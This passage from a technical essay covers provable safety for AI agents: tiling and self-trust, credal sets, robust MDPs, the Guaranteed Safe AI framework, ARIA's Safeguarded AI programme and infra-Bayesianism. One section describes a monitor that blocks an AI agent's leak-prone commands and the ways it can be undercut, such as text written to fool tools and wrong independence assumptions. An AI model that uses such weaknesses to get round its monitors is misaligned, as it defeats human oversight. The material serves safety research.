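
Write E(U) for the expected payoff. The successor may now perform b after reading s only if it has proved

$$s \rightarrow (b \rightarrow E(U) > 20).$$

To prove this, the successor supposes that s and b are both true. The axioms then give both probability 1. Conditioning on statements with probability 1 doesn't change an expectation, so E(U) equals E(U | s, b), which the successor can calculate from its model of the probabilistic part. If the result is above 20, the proof is complete.

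The parent then argues as in the logical scheme, which still requires a way around the Löbian obstacle, and concludes that the expected payoff is above $20 for every reading and every action. The parent doesn't need to predict the action because the expected payoff is now a quantity inside an ordinary logical statement, so the reasoning is monotonic again.

The repair works in this example if the coin is among the observed facts. If the coin lands tails, E(U) is 10, so the successor has no proof and does not act.

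One of two limits that Yudkowsky and Herreshoff concede is that every variable correlated with utility has to be observed. If only the suggester sees the coin, the model still gives heads a probability of one half, and the verifier repeats the earlier mistake. In practice, this allows only chance events that nobody can know about when the successor acts, such as a coin tossed afterwards.

The other limit is that the scheme cannot represent ordinary Bayesian evidence, meaning an observation that makes something else more or less likely. If P(s) is 1, the axioms imply that P(A | s) equals P(A) for any event A, so s cannot change the probability of anything. A designer could add a premise such as "if the camera shows heads, then P(heads) = 0.9", but would have to supply the probability for each reading, because the system cannot derive it with Bayes' theorem.

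### The doorway with a wet floor

Suppose the robot slips at the doorway only when the floor is wet. The floor is wet on one occasion in fifty, independently each time, and the robot then slips with probability one half. The overall chance of a slip is 0.02 × 0.5 = 0.01, as before.

The successor may cross if it has proved that the crossing is safe with probability at least 0.95. With someone always in the doorway, the probability is 0.99, so the verifier approves. If the suggester can see the floor and can wait, it can propose crossings only when the floor is wet. Each crossing is then safe with probability one half, and the probability that all ten are safe is about 0.001, instead of the 0.904 expected from ten independent crossings at 0.99. At one opportunity a minute, the suggester would need just over eight hours on average to find ten wet floors.

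The suggester's strategy depends on waiting. If the robot gets only ten opportunities to cross and can take or leave each one, the suggester cannot raise the total risk above 9.6%, which is the chance that at least one of the ten would lead to a slip. The suggester can choose when the robot crosses, but it cannot make the floor wet. With a fixed number of opportunities, the bound on total risk therefore holds even if the suggester is hostile, but the bound on the risk of each crossing that actually takes place does not.

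Under the repair, the verifier gets its own reliable floor sensor. It refuses to cross on a wet floor and approves on a dry one, so ten crossings are safe with probability 1 in this model. A sensor that gives the wrong reading once in a hundred times would still be very useful. By Bayes' theorem, a floor that reads "dry" is really wet with probability

$$\frac{0.02 \times 0.01}{0.02 \times 0.01 + 0.98 \times 0.99} \approx 0.0002,$$

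so the chance of a slip falls from one in a hundred to about one in ten thousand. This is precisely the calculation that the two axioms do not permit. The reading "dry" gets probability 1, and the probability of a wet floor stays at 0.02.

### Beliefs about one's own probabilities

To use its successor's probabilities, a parent needs beliefs about them. If both run the same system, these are beliefs about the system's own probabilities, and they can lead to paradox. An example is the sentence "this system gives this sentence a probability below 0.3". Suppose the system has exact access to its own probabilities. If it gives the sentence a probability below 0.3, the sentence is true, so the probability should be 1. If it gives the sentence 0.3 or more, the sentence is false, so the probability should be 0.

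In 2013 Paul Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Mihaly Barasz proposed a way out, which they called probabilistic reflection. The system knows its own probabilities to any desired precision, but never exactly:

$$a < P(\varphi) < b \quad\Rightarrow\quad P\big(a < P(\ulcorner\varphi\urcorner) < b\big) = 1.$$

The inner P is the system's symbol for its own probabilities. The system assigns the paradoxical sentence a probability of 0.3. It is certain that this probability lies between 0.2999 and 0.3001, but it gives a 30% chance that the probability is slightly below 0.3 and a 70% chance that it is 0.3 or higher. A fixed-point theorem shows that a consistent assignment of this kind exists, but the proof doesn't provide a way to compute one.

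*Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) credits Stuart Armstrong with the observation that Löb's theorem fails when "provable" is replaced with "has probability at least 0.9". The system can prove that 0 = 1 is false, so it can also prove that it gives 0 = 1 a probability below 0.9. It can therefore prove "if 0 = 1 has probability at least 0.9, then 0 = 1", because the condition is false. If Löb's theorem held, the system would then have to prove 0 = 1, which it does not. An ordinary logic cannot use this argument, because it would have to prove that 0 = 1 is not provable, which amounts to proving its own consistency.

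In principle, then, an agent can trust an exact copy of itself to within an arbitrarily small margin, without giving the copy a weaker logic. But Demski and colleagues point out that Armstrong did not prove that any agent tiles, and the argument needs a probability assignment that someone can actually compute. It also doesn't help in the coin example, where the verifier lacked a fact that the suggester had and was not wrong about its own logic.

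Researchers at MIRI also developed reflective oracles, which let Bayesian agents have hypotheses about themselves and similar agents. Demski explains in *seeking collaborators* why this does not solve the successor problem. Using a reflective oracle means assuming that a program can look ahead to the output of any computation, including its own. A parent with this power could look up what its successor will do, but the problem is how to trust a successor that the parent cannot predict.

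### Trusting one's later calculations

Logical induction, which Scott Garrabrant and colleagues introduced in 2016, drops the assumption of unlimited foresight. A logical inductor assigns probabilities to mathematical statements it has not yet settled and revises those probabilities as it computes. Before working out a distant digit of π, for instance, it might give each of the ten possible values a probability of about one tenth.

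The usual justification for the laws of probability is that anyone who breaks them will accept a set of bets that is certain to lose money. Demski and colleagues note that this argument assumes a bookmaker who sees every logical consequence of the agent's beliefs. No real agent can avoid losing to such a bookmaker. Logical induction requires only that no bookmaker with a sufficiently simple and quick method can keep winning.

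Logical inductors also have a property called self-trust. In simplified form, for a later time m and any threshold p,

$$P_n\big(\varphi \mid P_m(\varphi) > p\big) \gtrsim p.$$

If the inductor supposes that it will later give φ a probability above 0.9, then under that supposition it already gives φ a probability of about 0.9 or more. A parent should defer to a better-informed successor in the same way. However, this property holds only in the limit of long computation, and the inductor's early beliefs can be almost anything. The property also covers only beliefs, whereas a parent has to approve a successor that acts.

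*Probabilistic Tiling (Preliminary Attempt)*, a post from 2018 or earlier, tries to extend this to actions. At each step, the agent chooses an action and the program that will make the next choice. The post argues that, under four assumptions, an agent that maximises expected utility will always choose another such agent as its successor if it breaks ties in favour of doing so.

Suppose the parent rates some rival program strictly better than its successor. By the time the successor has to act, it will have computed what the rival would do, so it can take the same action. The environment gives the same reward for an action whichever program chose it. The successor picks the action with the highest expected utility, so by its own estimate it does at least as well as the rival. The parent trusts that estimate, so it cannot rate the rival strictly better.

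The first assumption is that "I take an action" has the same expected utility as the particular action the agent is going to take. This seemingly trivial assumption can fail when an agent that considers only what each choice would cause plays a guessing game against a near-perfect predictor. After every loss, the agent sees that the other choice would have won, so it comes to expect half a point from either choice but nothing from "I make a choice".

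The second assumption is fairness, which means the environment does not penalise an agent for how it reaches its decisions. The third is that the successor can compute the rival's next move in time. The post illustrates this last assumption with an environment that rewards a certain dance. If an agent doesn't quite remember the steps and cannot work out what a program that knows them would do next, it has a good reason to hand control to that program.

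The fourth assumption carries most of the weight. Conditional on a fact x, the parent's expectation must match the estimate it expects the successor to have:

$$E_{\text{now}}(U \mid x) = E_{\text{now}}\big(E_{\text{later}}(U) \mid x\big).$$

The coin example shows how the two sides can differ. Let x be "the coin landed tails", and let the successor perform the $50-or-$10 action without seeing the coin. The left-hand side is then $10, but the right-hand side is $30 because the successor would still estimate $30. The two sides agree only if the successor learns x before making its estimate. In the proof, the successor does know x, because x is a fact about its own action.

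According to the post, the fourth assumption is false in general but very plausible, though unproven, for logical inductors in the special case that the proof needs. A commenter objected that a logical inductor never becomes certain of a true but undecidable statement, even in the limit. The reply was that the proof needs only statements that the successor will have settled in time. That answers the objection, but in the same exchange the post's author admitted they had become less confident about this kind of trust.

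The proof has two further weaknesses that are harder to repair. It uses exact equalities, which logical inductors only approach. It also fails if the agent sometimes explores by trying an action that does not look best. But without exploration, the agent has no sound basis for estimating what would follow from actions it never takes, and the proof depends on those estimates.

### Agents that commit in advance

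Even an agent with perfect probabilities may want to change its successor. Demski and colleagues discuss counterfactual mugging, a problem in which a perfect predictor tosses a fair coin. On heads, it asks the agent for $10. On tails, it pays the agent $100, but only if the agent would have handed over the $10 on heads. Before the toss, a policy of paying has an expected value of ½ × 100 − ½ × 10 = $45. After seeing heads, the agent would only lose $10 by paying, so an agent that acts on its updated beliefs refuses. Before the toss, that agent would rewrite itself to pay if it could, so its design does not tile.

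Updateless decision theory, proposed by Wei Dai in 2009, removes this motive. An updateless agent takes the action it would have wanted to commit to beforehand, judged by its original probabilities, so it pays the $10. Demski and colleagues ask when such an agent has no reason to modify itself. They define one agent as trusting another if it does not prefer to modify the other when it has the opportunity. They describe their theorems as mathematical sketches.

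The simplest of these is about an agent that chooses its whole policy at once, with a response for every possible observation. If utility depends only on outward behaviour, any policy that includes self-modification is worth the same as one that behaves identically without it. So the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself. Demski and colleagues find this unsatisfying, since an agent that has worked out every response in advance is not trusting a successor it cannot predict.

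A more realistic agent makes each choice as it arises, but its choices can then be badly coordinated. In one example, the agent chooses twice between a green and a red button, and its memory of the first choice is erased before the second. It earns $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times, and nothing for a mixture. If it believes that its other choice will be red with probability q, it expects to earn $10(1 − q) from green and $5q from red. It therefore presses red whenever q is above two thirds, even though pressing green twice would pay twice as much as pressing red twice. Such an agent could gain by modifying itself.

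The second theorem rules out such traps by assumption. Demski and colleagues admit that the agent then trusts itself only because they have assumed that it thinks well of its own decisions.

The third theorem does more, because the agent has to reason about its own decision rule. Let m be an action that modifies the agent so that it will later take action c. Let m̂ be an action that looks the same from outside but changes nothing. Write "best" for whichever later action the agent's rule will select. Slightly simplified, the proof is

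$$E(u \mid m) = E(u \mid \hat m,\ \text{later } c) \le \max_{a,\,a'} E(u \mid a,\ \text{later } a') \le \max_{a} E(u \mid a,\ \text{later best}) = \max_{a} E(u \mid a),$$

where a is a present action that modifies nothing and a′ is any later action.

The first equality assumes fairness, meaning that forcing the later action is worth exactly as much as taking it anyway. The next step holds because no pair of actions can beat the best pair. The last equality holds because the agent already knows that its later self will follow the rule, even if it doesn't know which action the rule will select, so the condition "later best" adds no information. The theorem also assumes that the action the rule selects belongs to the best pair, which excludes the trap with the two buttons.

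The remaining step assumes that the agent expects at least as much from "whatever turns out to be best" as from the best specific pair of actions. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what it is. They think the assumption almost violates the principle that a parent cannot predict its successor. The assumption also holds if the agent overestimates how well its later self will choose.

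The logical scheme proved that a successor's actions lead to the goal or to nothing, as long as the premises are true. The third theorem proves only that the agent expects no gain from changing itself, because every expectation in the theorem uses the agent's own beliefs. This matters for safety because an agent with wrong beliefs about the doorway will cross when it should not, and will still see no reason to change. The theorem also does not cover a hostile suggester, since it assumes that the later choice maximises the same utility under the same prior probabilities.

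### What remains unproven for bounded agents

The third theorem assumes that each self-modification changes only one response and that no modification leads to another. Demski and colleagues call these restrictions severe and expect that future work can relax them considerably. They also assume an agent that can calculate expectations about its own expectations. Probabilistic reflection would make such calculations consistent, but not computable in practice.

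They want to replace this idealised agent with one based on logical induction. The first difficulty is that an updateless agent acts on its initial probabilities, and a logical inductor's initial probabilities are nearly arbitrary because it has had no time to compute better ones. The agent should therefore act as if it had updated whenever that benefits it.

A variant of the counterfactual mugging shows when an agent should learn from what it observes. The coin has an unknown bias, and the agent sees some practice tosses first. If the predictor considers only what the agent would do after those particular tosses, the agent should use them to estimate the probability of heads, h, and pay if 100(1 − h) exceeds 10h, which means h is below 10/11. If the predictor instead averages over all the practice tosses the agent might have seen, the agent should ignore them and pay. Demski and colleagues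 want an agent that treats the results of its own calculations in the same way, but it is not yet clear how to build one.

It is also unclear what counts as an observation for an agent that learns by thinking. Its knowledge includes every probability it has computed so far. A sentence listing all of these is longer than any sentence to which it has assigned a probability, so the agent cannot directly evaluate how likely it was to end up with those beliefs. Sam Eisenstat has proposed a modified form of logical induction that can handle such long sentences. The agent would still need sensible beliefs about what would follow from different responses to them, and Demski and colleagues have only conjectures about how to achieve this.

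In *seeking collaborators*, Demski mentions a limited tiling result for agents based on logical induction, and counts this area among those with the clearest open problems. He had lost interest in the purely logical approach because he thought it was better to prove properties of the system as a whole than to prove a safety condition for every action. At the time, he knew of nobody else from the earlier work on tiling who was still pursuing it.

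An agent that learns from experience can try a change to itself, observe the results and reverse it. But the consequences of a permanent change never end, so the agent can never finish observing them. Demski and colleagues therefore expect that even the most realistic theorems will have to limit which changes an agent may make to itself.

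## Proofs when the probabilities themselves are unknown

The doorway bounds so far assume an overall slip probability of exactly 0.01. Suppose the robot has never driven on this floor, and tests on similar floors support only a range of 0.005 to 0.02. Nobody knows which value is right or how likely each one is. A proof can still bound the risk if it holds for every value in the range.

The standard tool is the credal set. *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (2026) credits Isaac Levi with the term, which he used for a closed, convex set of distributions that represents a belief, and Peter Walley with a general theory built around such sets. Given a credal set C and a quantity f, such as a payoff, the lower expectation is the smallest average that any distribution in the set allows:

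$$\underline{E}(f) = \min_{P \in C} E_P(f).$$

If f is 1 when the specification holds and 0 otherwise, this is the lowest probability of safety under any distribution in C. A proof that this probability is at least 1 − ε covers the true distribution, whichever it is, provided that C contains it.

Known probabilities and open choices are the two extremes. If C contains a single distribution, the lower expectation is the ordinary average. If C contains every distribution over the possible outcomes, it includes the one that makes the worst outcome certain, so the lower expectation is the value of the worst outcome. At the doorway, the set for the person is as large as possible, while the set for the slip is a narrow range. Ten safe crossings are least likely when someone is always in the doorway and every slip has probability 0.02:

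$$0.98^{10} \approx 0.817.$$

With a slip probability of exactly 0.01, the guarantee was 0.904.

Unlike averages, lower expectations can add up to less than the lower expectation of the total. Suppose a coin's bias is completely unknown. A ticket that pays $1 on heads has a lower expectation of zero, since the coin might always land tails, and a ticket that pays $1 on tails has a lower expectation of zero for the same reason. Together the tickets always pay $1, so their combined lower expectation is $1. An engineer who bounds two parts of a system separately and adds the results therefore gets a valid lower bound, but analyzing the whole system may give a much better one.

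### Intervals in a Markov decision process

An interval MDP gives a range for each transition probability instead of a number. A robust MDP is more general and assigns a credal set C(s, a) to each state s and action a. At every step the scheduler now settles both the action and the distribution, so the recursion for the lowest probability of staying safe has a second minimum:

$$V_k(s) = \min_{a}\ \min_{p \in C(s,a)} \sum_{s'} p(s')\, V_{k-1}(s').$$

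The inner minimum is easy to find when the sets are intervals. Suppose a crossing can end in a collision, with the robot stuck in the door frame, or with the robot through. The chances of staying safe from there on are 0, 0.8 and 1, and the probabilities of the three outcomes lie in the ranges 0.005–0.02, 0.03–0.10 and 0.85–0.96. Each outcome first gets its minimum probability, for a total of 0.885. The remaining 0.115 is then assigned starting with the worst outcome. Adding 0.015 to the collision and 0.07 to getting stuck brings both to their maximum, and the last 0.03 goes to getting through. The worst distribution is therefore 0.02, 0.10 and 0.88, and the guaranteed chance of staying safe is 0.10 × 0.8 + 0.88 = 0.96.

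The recursion is valid because the scheduler may pick a distribution in each state independently of its picks in other states. This condition, called rectangularity, splits one large problem into a small one for each state. It can also make the bound far too cautious when several states depend on the same unknown number.

Suppose a robot meets the same courier twice. Each time, the courier steps left with probability q and right otherwise, where q is fixed but unknown, between 0.1 and 0.9. They collide only if the courier steps left at the first meeting and right at the second. This has probability q(1 − q), which is at most 0.25. A rectangular model lets the scheduler choose q separately for each meeting. The worst choice is q = 0.9 at the first and q = 0.1 at the second, which gives a collision probability of 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. This bound is valid because the model includes every fixed q,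 but it is more than three times the true worst case. Finding the exact figure requires searching for the worst single q over the whole run, and such searches are intractable in general when there are many linked unknowns.

Rectangularity does not worsen the bound at the doorway, because 0.02 is the worst slip probability at every crossing. It also extends the proof to slips that are not independent, since the scheduler may change the slip probability between crossings in response to anything that has happened. The figure of 0.817 holds as long as the chance of the next slip never exceeds 0.02, whatever happened before.

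### Failures that depend on one another

Sometimes an engineer knows how often something fails overall, but not whether the failures tend to happen together. Suppose each of the ten crossings has a slip probability of 0.01, averaged over all days, and the slips may be correlated in any way. The credal set then contains every joint distribution that gives each crossing a slip probability of 0.01.

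The chance that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their chances. So the robot slips at least once in ten crossings with probability at most 10 × 0.01 = 0.10. A collision requires a slip, so all ten crossings are safe with probability at least 0.90, whatever the person does.

The bound is exact if two slips never happen in the same run, because one run in ten then contains a single slip. If a wet floor makes all ten slips happen together, 99% of runs contain no slip. Clustering therefore helps, at least if we count runs with a collision rather than the number of collisions. Assuming independence raised the guarantee only from 0.90 to 0.904 here. It matters more over a hundred crossings, where the chances of a slip add up to 1 and the bound guarantees nothing, while independence still gives a guarantee of about 0.37.

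When harm requires several safeguards to fail at once, the bound we can prove depends heavily on whether the failures are independent. Suppose two detectors watch the doorway and each misses 5% of the people in it. If the misses are independent, both detectors miss 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25% of people. Without independence, we know only that joint misses cannot be more common than the misses of either detector, so the bound we can prove is 5%, the same as with one detector. The true figure could be that high if, for example, both detectors miss people in dark clothes. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* suggests the same multiplication for a car that detects objects by lidar, camera and radar, but only where the failures are independent. Using different kinds of sensor makes independence more plausible, though fog can affect both cameras and lidar.

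### Bounding what an AI agent may leak

Software agents face both problems. *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents*, by Alaia Solko-Breslin and colleagues, bounds the probability that an agent breaks a security policy, and the bound holds however the uncertain facts are correlated. A monitor intercepts each command before it runs and blocks it if the bound is too high.

In the main example, an agent runs a redaction tool on file A to remove sensitive data, merges the result with file B, and sends it to an outside company. File A is sensitive with probability 0.9, file B is sensitive with probability 0.2, and the tool fails with probability 0.1. Data leaks if A is sensitive and the tool fails, or if B is sensitive. The first case has probability at most 0.1, the smaller of 0.9 and 0.1. Adding 0.2 for file B gives an upper bound of 0.3 on the probability of a leak. If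 these events were independent, the probability would be 0.272, so a monitor that blocks transfers at a risk of 30% would allow this one.

Assuming that two runs of the redaction tool are independent can greatly understate the risk that both fail. If they were independent, that probability would be 0.01. But a tool that misses a name the first time will probably miss it again, so the true probability may still be 0.1, the same as for a single run.

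A linear program can find the highest risk over all joint distributions, but it needs a variable for every combination of true and false facts. With 30 facts, that is more than a billion variables. Solko-Breslin and colleagues therefore keep only the probability of each fact and of each pair of facts, 465 numbers in total. They arrange these in a matrix and require it to be positive semidefinite, as the matrix of every genuine joint distribution is. A solver then finds the highest risk among all such matrices. Some of these matrices correspond to no genuine distribution, so the result may be higher than the true maximum, but it is never lower.

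The tests used 197 sequences of shell commands from the Intercode-NL2Bash benchmark, 377 agent runs from ATBench, and six analyses of whether cryptographic software leaks secrets through shared registers. For the first two groups, the team generated the probabilities at random and left out runs with more than 12 input facts and rules combined, because it could not compute the exact worst case for those. It then set risk limits of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 and checked whether the monitor blocked the same actions as the exact calculation would.

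The monitor never let through an action whose worst-case risk was over the limit, as the theorem guarantees. The more informative result is that it rarely blocked actions unnecessarily. In the main comparison, it did so only on ATBench at the limit of 0.8, where 1.7% of the blocked actions should have gone through. These figures measure how close the bound is to the exact worst case on short runs, not the number of real leaks.

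A rival method that samples facts independently caught only 60% to 70% of the violations among the shell commands. Solko-Breslin and colleagues attribute the missed violations to the independence assumption, but that explains only some of them, because the method also drew each uncertain probability at random from its range. When they used the top of each range instead, it caught 83% to 96%.

The calculation took 0.22 seconds on average for the shell commands and 0.30 seconds for ATBench. Praline, an earlier tool with sound bounds, took 1.0 and 7.2 seconds. Praline was faster on the register analyses, taking 0.33 seconds compared with 1.9 seconds for the calculation.

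The method assumes that attackers cannot influence how often the tools fail, which is a strong assumption when the threat is someone who writes text to fool them. It also needs a rule for what each command does to sensitive data, and nobody can write such rules in advance for scripts that an agent writes during the run. On long runs that merge many inputs, the bound can reach 1 even if each probability is tiny, for the same reason that no guarantee remains after a hundred crossings. The method can use partial knowledge of the correlations to improve the bound.

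### The Guaranteed Safe AI framework

David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and fifteen co-authors made sets of distributions part of the definition of a safe system in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. Write S for the set of states, A for actions, O for observations, Π for policies and M for world models. Δ(X) stands for all probability distributions over X, and 𝒫(X) for all subsets of X. The definition has three parts besides the policy:

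$$m: S \times A \to \mathcal{P}(\Delta(O \times S)), \qquad \psi: \Pi \times M \to [0,1], \qquad V_\psi: \Pi \times M \to \mathcal{P}([0,1]).$$

The world model m maps each state and action to a set of distributions over the next observation and the next state. The specification ψ assigns each policy and world model a score between 0 and 1. The verifier V computes or estimates that score and may return a range. A system counts as guaranteed safe if the verifier's result falls in a permissible set.

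For the doorway, ψ can be the lowest probability of ten safe crossings, which is about 0.817. A verifier might return the range 0.816 to 0.818. A regulator would accept the robot if the required minimum were 0.8, but not if it were 0.9.

The definition gives each state and action its own set, so it cannot directly express an unknown that several states share, such as the courier's habit q. A modeller can still express q by making it part of the state.

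Dalrymple and his co-authors recommend modelling people with nondeterminism. They doubt that anyone can build a model of human behaviour that is both highly accurate and understandable, and say that such a model would itself be an artificial general intelligence. A world model can instead list a set of possible behaviours for each person, some of which may involve chance, and the verifier must then check the specification for every combination of behaviours. The same world model may describe a robot's motors precisely and the people around it only loosely. Jobst Heitzig took a similar view in a reply to Omohundro (2024), *Request for areas of confusion about AI safety and formal physics*. He doubted that probabilistic models suit human behaviour or unique large-scale events, and found worst-case reasoning more natural for anything presented as a guarantee.

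The framework also ranks verifiers by the strength of what they establish:

| Level | What the verifier provides |
|---|---|
| 0 | No quantitative guarantee |
| 1–3 | Tests, first ad hoc, then standardised, then randomised |
| 4–5 | An automated search for failures, at level 5 also using the system's internal states |
| 6–7 | A search that would cover every input if it ran forever |
| 8 | The same, with a bound on how much remains uncovered after a finite time |
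| 9 | A sound upper bound on the probability of failure |
| 10 | The same, with a proof short enough for people to read and check |

Dalrymple and his co-authors want level 8 or higher for strong guarantees. The doorway calculation reaches level 10, but a proof about a neural network would be far too long for anyone to read. They consider level 9 enough for a formal proof, because people can trust a long proof if they understand the program that checks it. That program may need only a few hundred lines of code.

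### What ARIA has built on it

Dalrymple also launched Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme at the British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). *Mathematics for Safe AI* (Dalrymple, 2023) had proposed combining scientific world models with mathematical proofs. The programme's original plan was to develop mathematical tools, train a "gatekeeper" AI to use them, and try the result in practice.

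ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* lists 22 theory projects, including work on supermartingale certificates and the mathematics of probabilistic programs, and names imprecise probability as one of the group's fields. Nine teams later prepared applications. The University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025) describes two of them. One planned to use the PRISM model checker on AI that analyses business processes, and the other planned to write safety specifications for AI that coordinates electric cars, heat pumps and batteries on the power grid.

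ARIA has since dropped the gatekeeper. ARIA (2025) said it would probably have rejected every applicant for the machine-learning contract, because it expected many of the necessary capabilities to appear soon anyway. In the revised plan, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), Ammann moves the £18 million set aside for that contract to the tools and adds that an international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely.

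According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, the agency also cancelled a second round of cyber-physical projects, let the existing ones finish, and is putting £22 million into eight cybersecurity projects that test whether AI can help prove production software and hardware correct. In August 2026 ARIA reorganised its research areas and moved the programme into one named Trust Everything, Everywhere. According to ARIA's note on *Mathematics for Safe AI*, the old area's remit continues in full and no active funding was affected. Nora Ammann now directs the programme, with Dalrymple as technical adviser, and it is due to end in late 2027.

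The new choice of applications matters more for proofs about unknown probabilities than the reorganisation does. Ammann still wants the tools to handle both Bayesian and Knightian uncertainty, and to move from probabilistic to imprecise probabilistic models. But a proof that a program never reveals a key usually only has to cover the worst case. Credal sets would be more useful for power grids and robots, which ARIA has put off until the tools mature.

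### When a new fact makes the answer vaguer

Credal sets cause a problem of their own when an agent learns something. For example, someone tosses a fair coin and, separately, a coin that lands heads with an unknown probability q. A machine then reports only whether the two results differ. Before the report, the probability that the fair coin shows heads is ½.

Suppose the machine reports "different". Either the fair coin landed heads and the other tails, which has probability ½(1 − q), or the reverse happened, which has probability ½q. Therefore

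$$P(\text{fair coin heads} \mid \text{different}) = \frac{\tfrac12(1-q)}{\tfrac12(1-q) + \tfrac12 q} = 1-q.$$

Since q can be anything from 0 to 1, so can the answer. If the report is "same", the probability is q, which can also be anything from 0 to 1. The agent knows in advance that either report will replace an exact probability with complete ignorance, an effect statisticians call dilation.

Dilation also changes decisions. Suppose a bet on the fair coin wins $11 on heads and loses $10 on tails. Before the report, the bet is worth $0.50 on average, so the agent accepts. After either report, the lower expectation is a loss of $10, so the agent declines. Beforehand, the agent would therefore pay up to $0.50 not to hear the report. A parent that thinks the bet is worth taking would know that a successor who hears the report will refuse the bet.

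### Infra-Bayesianism

Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel introduced infra-Bayesianism in 2020 as a theory of learning and acting with sets of distributions. Its update rule avoids the inconsistency by also counting the payoffs in the cases that did not occur. Let L be the event that the agent observed, f the payoff of an option it now has, and g the payoff its plan would have earned if L had not happened. The agent ranks its options by

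$$\min_{P \in C}\Big[P(L)\,E_P(f \mid L) + P(\text{not } L)\,E_P(g \mid \text{not } L)\Big].$$

The full rule then rescales this number so that payoffs of exactly 0 and 1 keep their values. This rescaling does not change the ranking.

Suppose the agent faces the same bet again, plans to accept it after either report, and then receives the report "different". Accepting now contributes ½(1 − q) × 11 − ½q × 10 = 5.5 − 10.5q. The plan's payoff under the other report contributes ½q × 11 − ½(1 − q) × 10 = 10.5q − 5. The q terms cancel, so the two contributions add up to $0.50 whatever the unknown bias is. If the agent declines now, only the second term remains, and its lowest value is −$5. Accepting has the better worst case, so the agent accepts, as it had planned.

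The formula is the lower expectation of the whole plan under the original credal set. An agent that starts with the best plan therefore never has a reason to abandon it, like the updateless agents that judge every action by their original probabilities. However, the updated beliefs depend on g, and therefore on the agent's payoffs and what it would have done in other circumstances, so a successor that reports only its current range of probabilities no longer gives the parent enough information to decide.

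The usual guarantees for a Bayesian learner require one of its hypotheses to describe the environment correctly, which is unrealistic when the environment is far more complicated than the learner. Infra-Bayesianism also relaxes this assumption, by allowing hypotheses that describe the environment only partly. For example, the hypothesis "the gate is unlocked in every even minute" allows any behaviour in the odd minutes, so its credal set contains every distribution consistent with that rule. A robot can learn the rule and rely on it even if a caretaker controls the gate unpredictably in the odd minutes.

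*Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (2025), which ARIA helped to fund, includes a class of robust MDPs with hypotheses of this kind. At each step and in each state, a hypothesis recommends one action and predicts nothing about the others. For the recommended action, it claims only that

$$E[f(s') + r] \ge c,$$

where r is the reward, s′ the next state, f a function with values between 0 and 1, and c a constant. If f rates how good the next state is, the hypothesis promises that reward and prospects together will average at least c. Every distribution that keeps this promise belongs to the credal set.

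Regret measures how much a learner loses because it did not know the right hypothesis from the start. In a bandit problem, an agent repeatedly picks one of several options and sees the reward. If C(a) is the true credal set for option a, the regret after T rounds is

$$R_T = T \cdot \max_a \min_{P \in C(a)} E_P(r)\ -\ E\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t\Big].$$

The first term is what the agent could guarantee if it knew the sets. *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* points out that this standard is easier to meet than the one in smoothed online learning, a related problem that compares the learner with the best hypothesis in hindsight. However, a learner in a robust bandit has to learn the credal set.

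Suppose one option pays $1 with a probability that varies but never falls below 0.6, and another pays $1 with probability 0.5. Someone who knew this could guarantee $0.60 a round. If a learner's regret never exceeds √T dollars, it is at most $100 after 10,000 rounds, so the learner has earned at least $0.59 a round on average. If the first option pays with probability 0.9, the learner may earn more, but the bound does not guarantee it. The bound also does not cover harm during the early rounds, while the learner is still finding out which option to trust.

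### Does the worst case waste too much?

A Bayesian would object that worst-case choices give up expected value. Suppose a crossing earns the robot 1 point, a collision loses it 60, and someone is always in the doorway. The expected score per crossing is then 1 − 60p, where p is the chance of a slip. In the worst case, p = 0.02, this is −0.2, so an agent that maximises the lower expectation never crosses. A Bayesian who considers every value between 0.005 and 0.02 equally likely uses the mean, 0.0125, and expects to gain 0.25 points per crossing. If slips turn out to be rare, the cautious robot has given up many points unnecessarily.

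*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) does not settle this, because the advantage its title claims is in worst-case performance, which such agents maximise anyway. A better reply is that the proof and the robot's choice of action can use different standards. A designer can use the credal set to rule out any action with an unacceptable collision risk, and let the robot choose among the rest by its best estimate. The robot then crosses if a 2% risk per crossing is acceptable, and otherwise does not, despite the expected gain of 0.25 points.

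*On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* mentions a more principled defence, that natural axioms about preferences imply the rule of maximising worst-case expected utility. This shows that the rule is coherent, but a Bayesian can also derive expected utility from axioms, and will reject axioms that imply a different rule.

The other objection is that the set is arbitrary. Nothing about the floor singles out 0.02 as the upper limit, and a limit of 0.021 would lower the guarantee from 0.817 to 0.809. Manchingal, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Epistemic Artificial Intelligence is Essential for Machine Learning Models*, reply that Bayesian priors are arbitrary too, and that a poor one can bias learning for a long time. They also argue that a single distribution cannot express ignorance. Someone drawing from a standard pack of cards gives the ace of spades a probability of 1/52.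 If the pack may have missing or duplicate cards, they might settle on the same number, which would not show how much less they know.

A Bayesian can answer that a prior over possible packs records the difference. Manchingal and colleagues accept that such layered models may help, but think they require a great deal of computation for large problems. They want to extend Bayesian methods rather than abandon them. Their experiments used image classification, so the results have little bearing on which rule an agent should act on.

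For a safety proof, credal sets have a more practical advantage. An engineer who doubts the upper limit can raise it, and the new guarantee will still cover every case the old one did. No prior can be made safer in this way for every specification at once, because giving more weight to one possibility takes weight from another. A uniform prior over slip rates from 0.005 to 0.02 gives a probability of 0.883 that all ten crossings are safe, if the unknown rate is the same each time. That is a reasonable average over the engineer's beliefs, but if the slip rate on this floor is 0.02, the robot's real chance is 0.817.

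## From a proof about a model to a claim about the world

Every guarantee for the doorway so far depends on an assumed number, such as a slip probability of 0.01, which the proof cannot check. Before applying the result to a real robot, someone has to find out how often that robot slips, usually by testing it.

### What 299 clean crossings show

Suppose an engineer drives the robot through the empty doorway 299 times and it never slips. If slips are independent and have probability 0.01, the chance of this is

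$$0.99^{299} \approx 0.0495,$$

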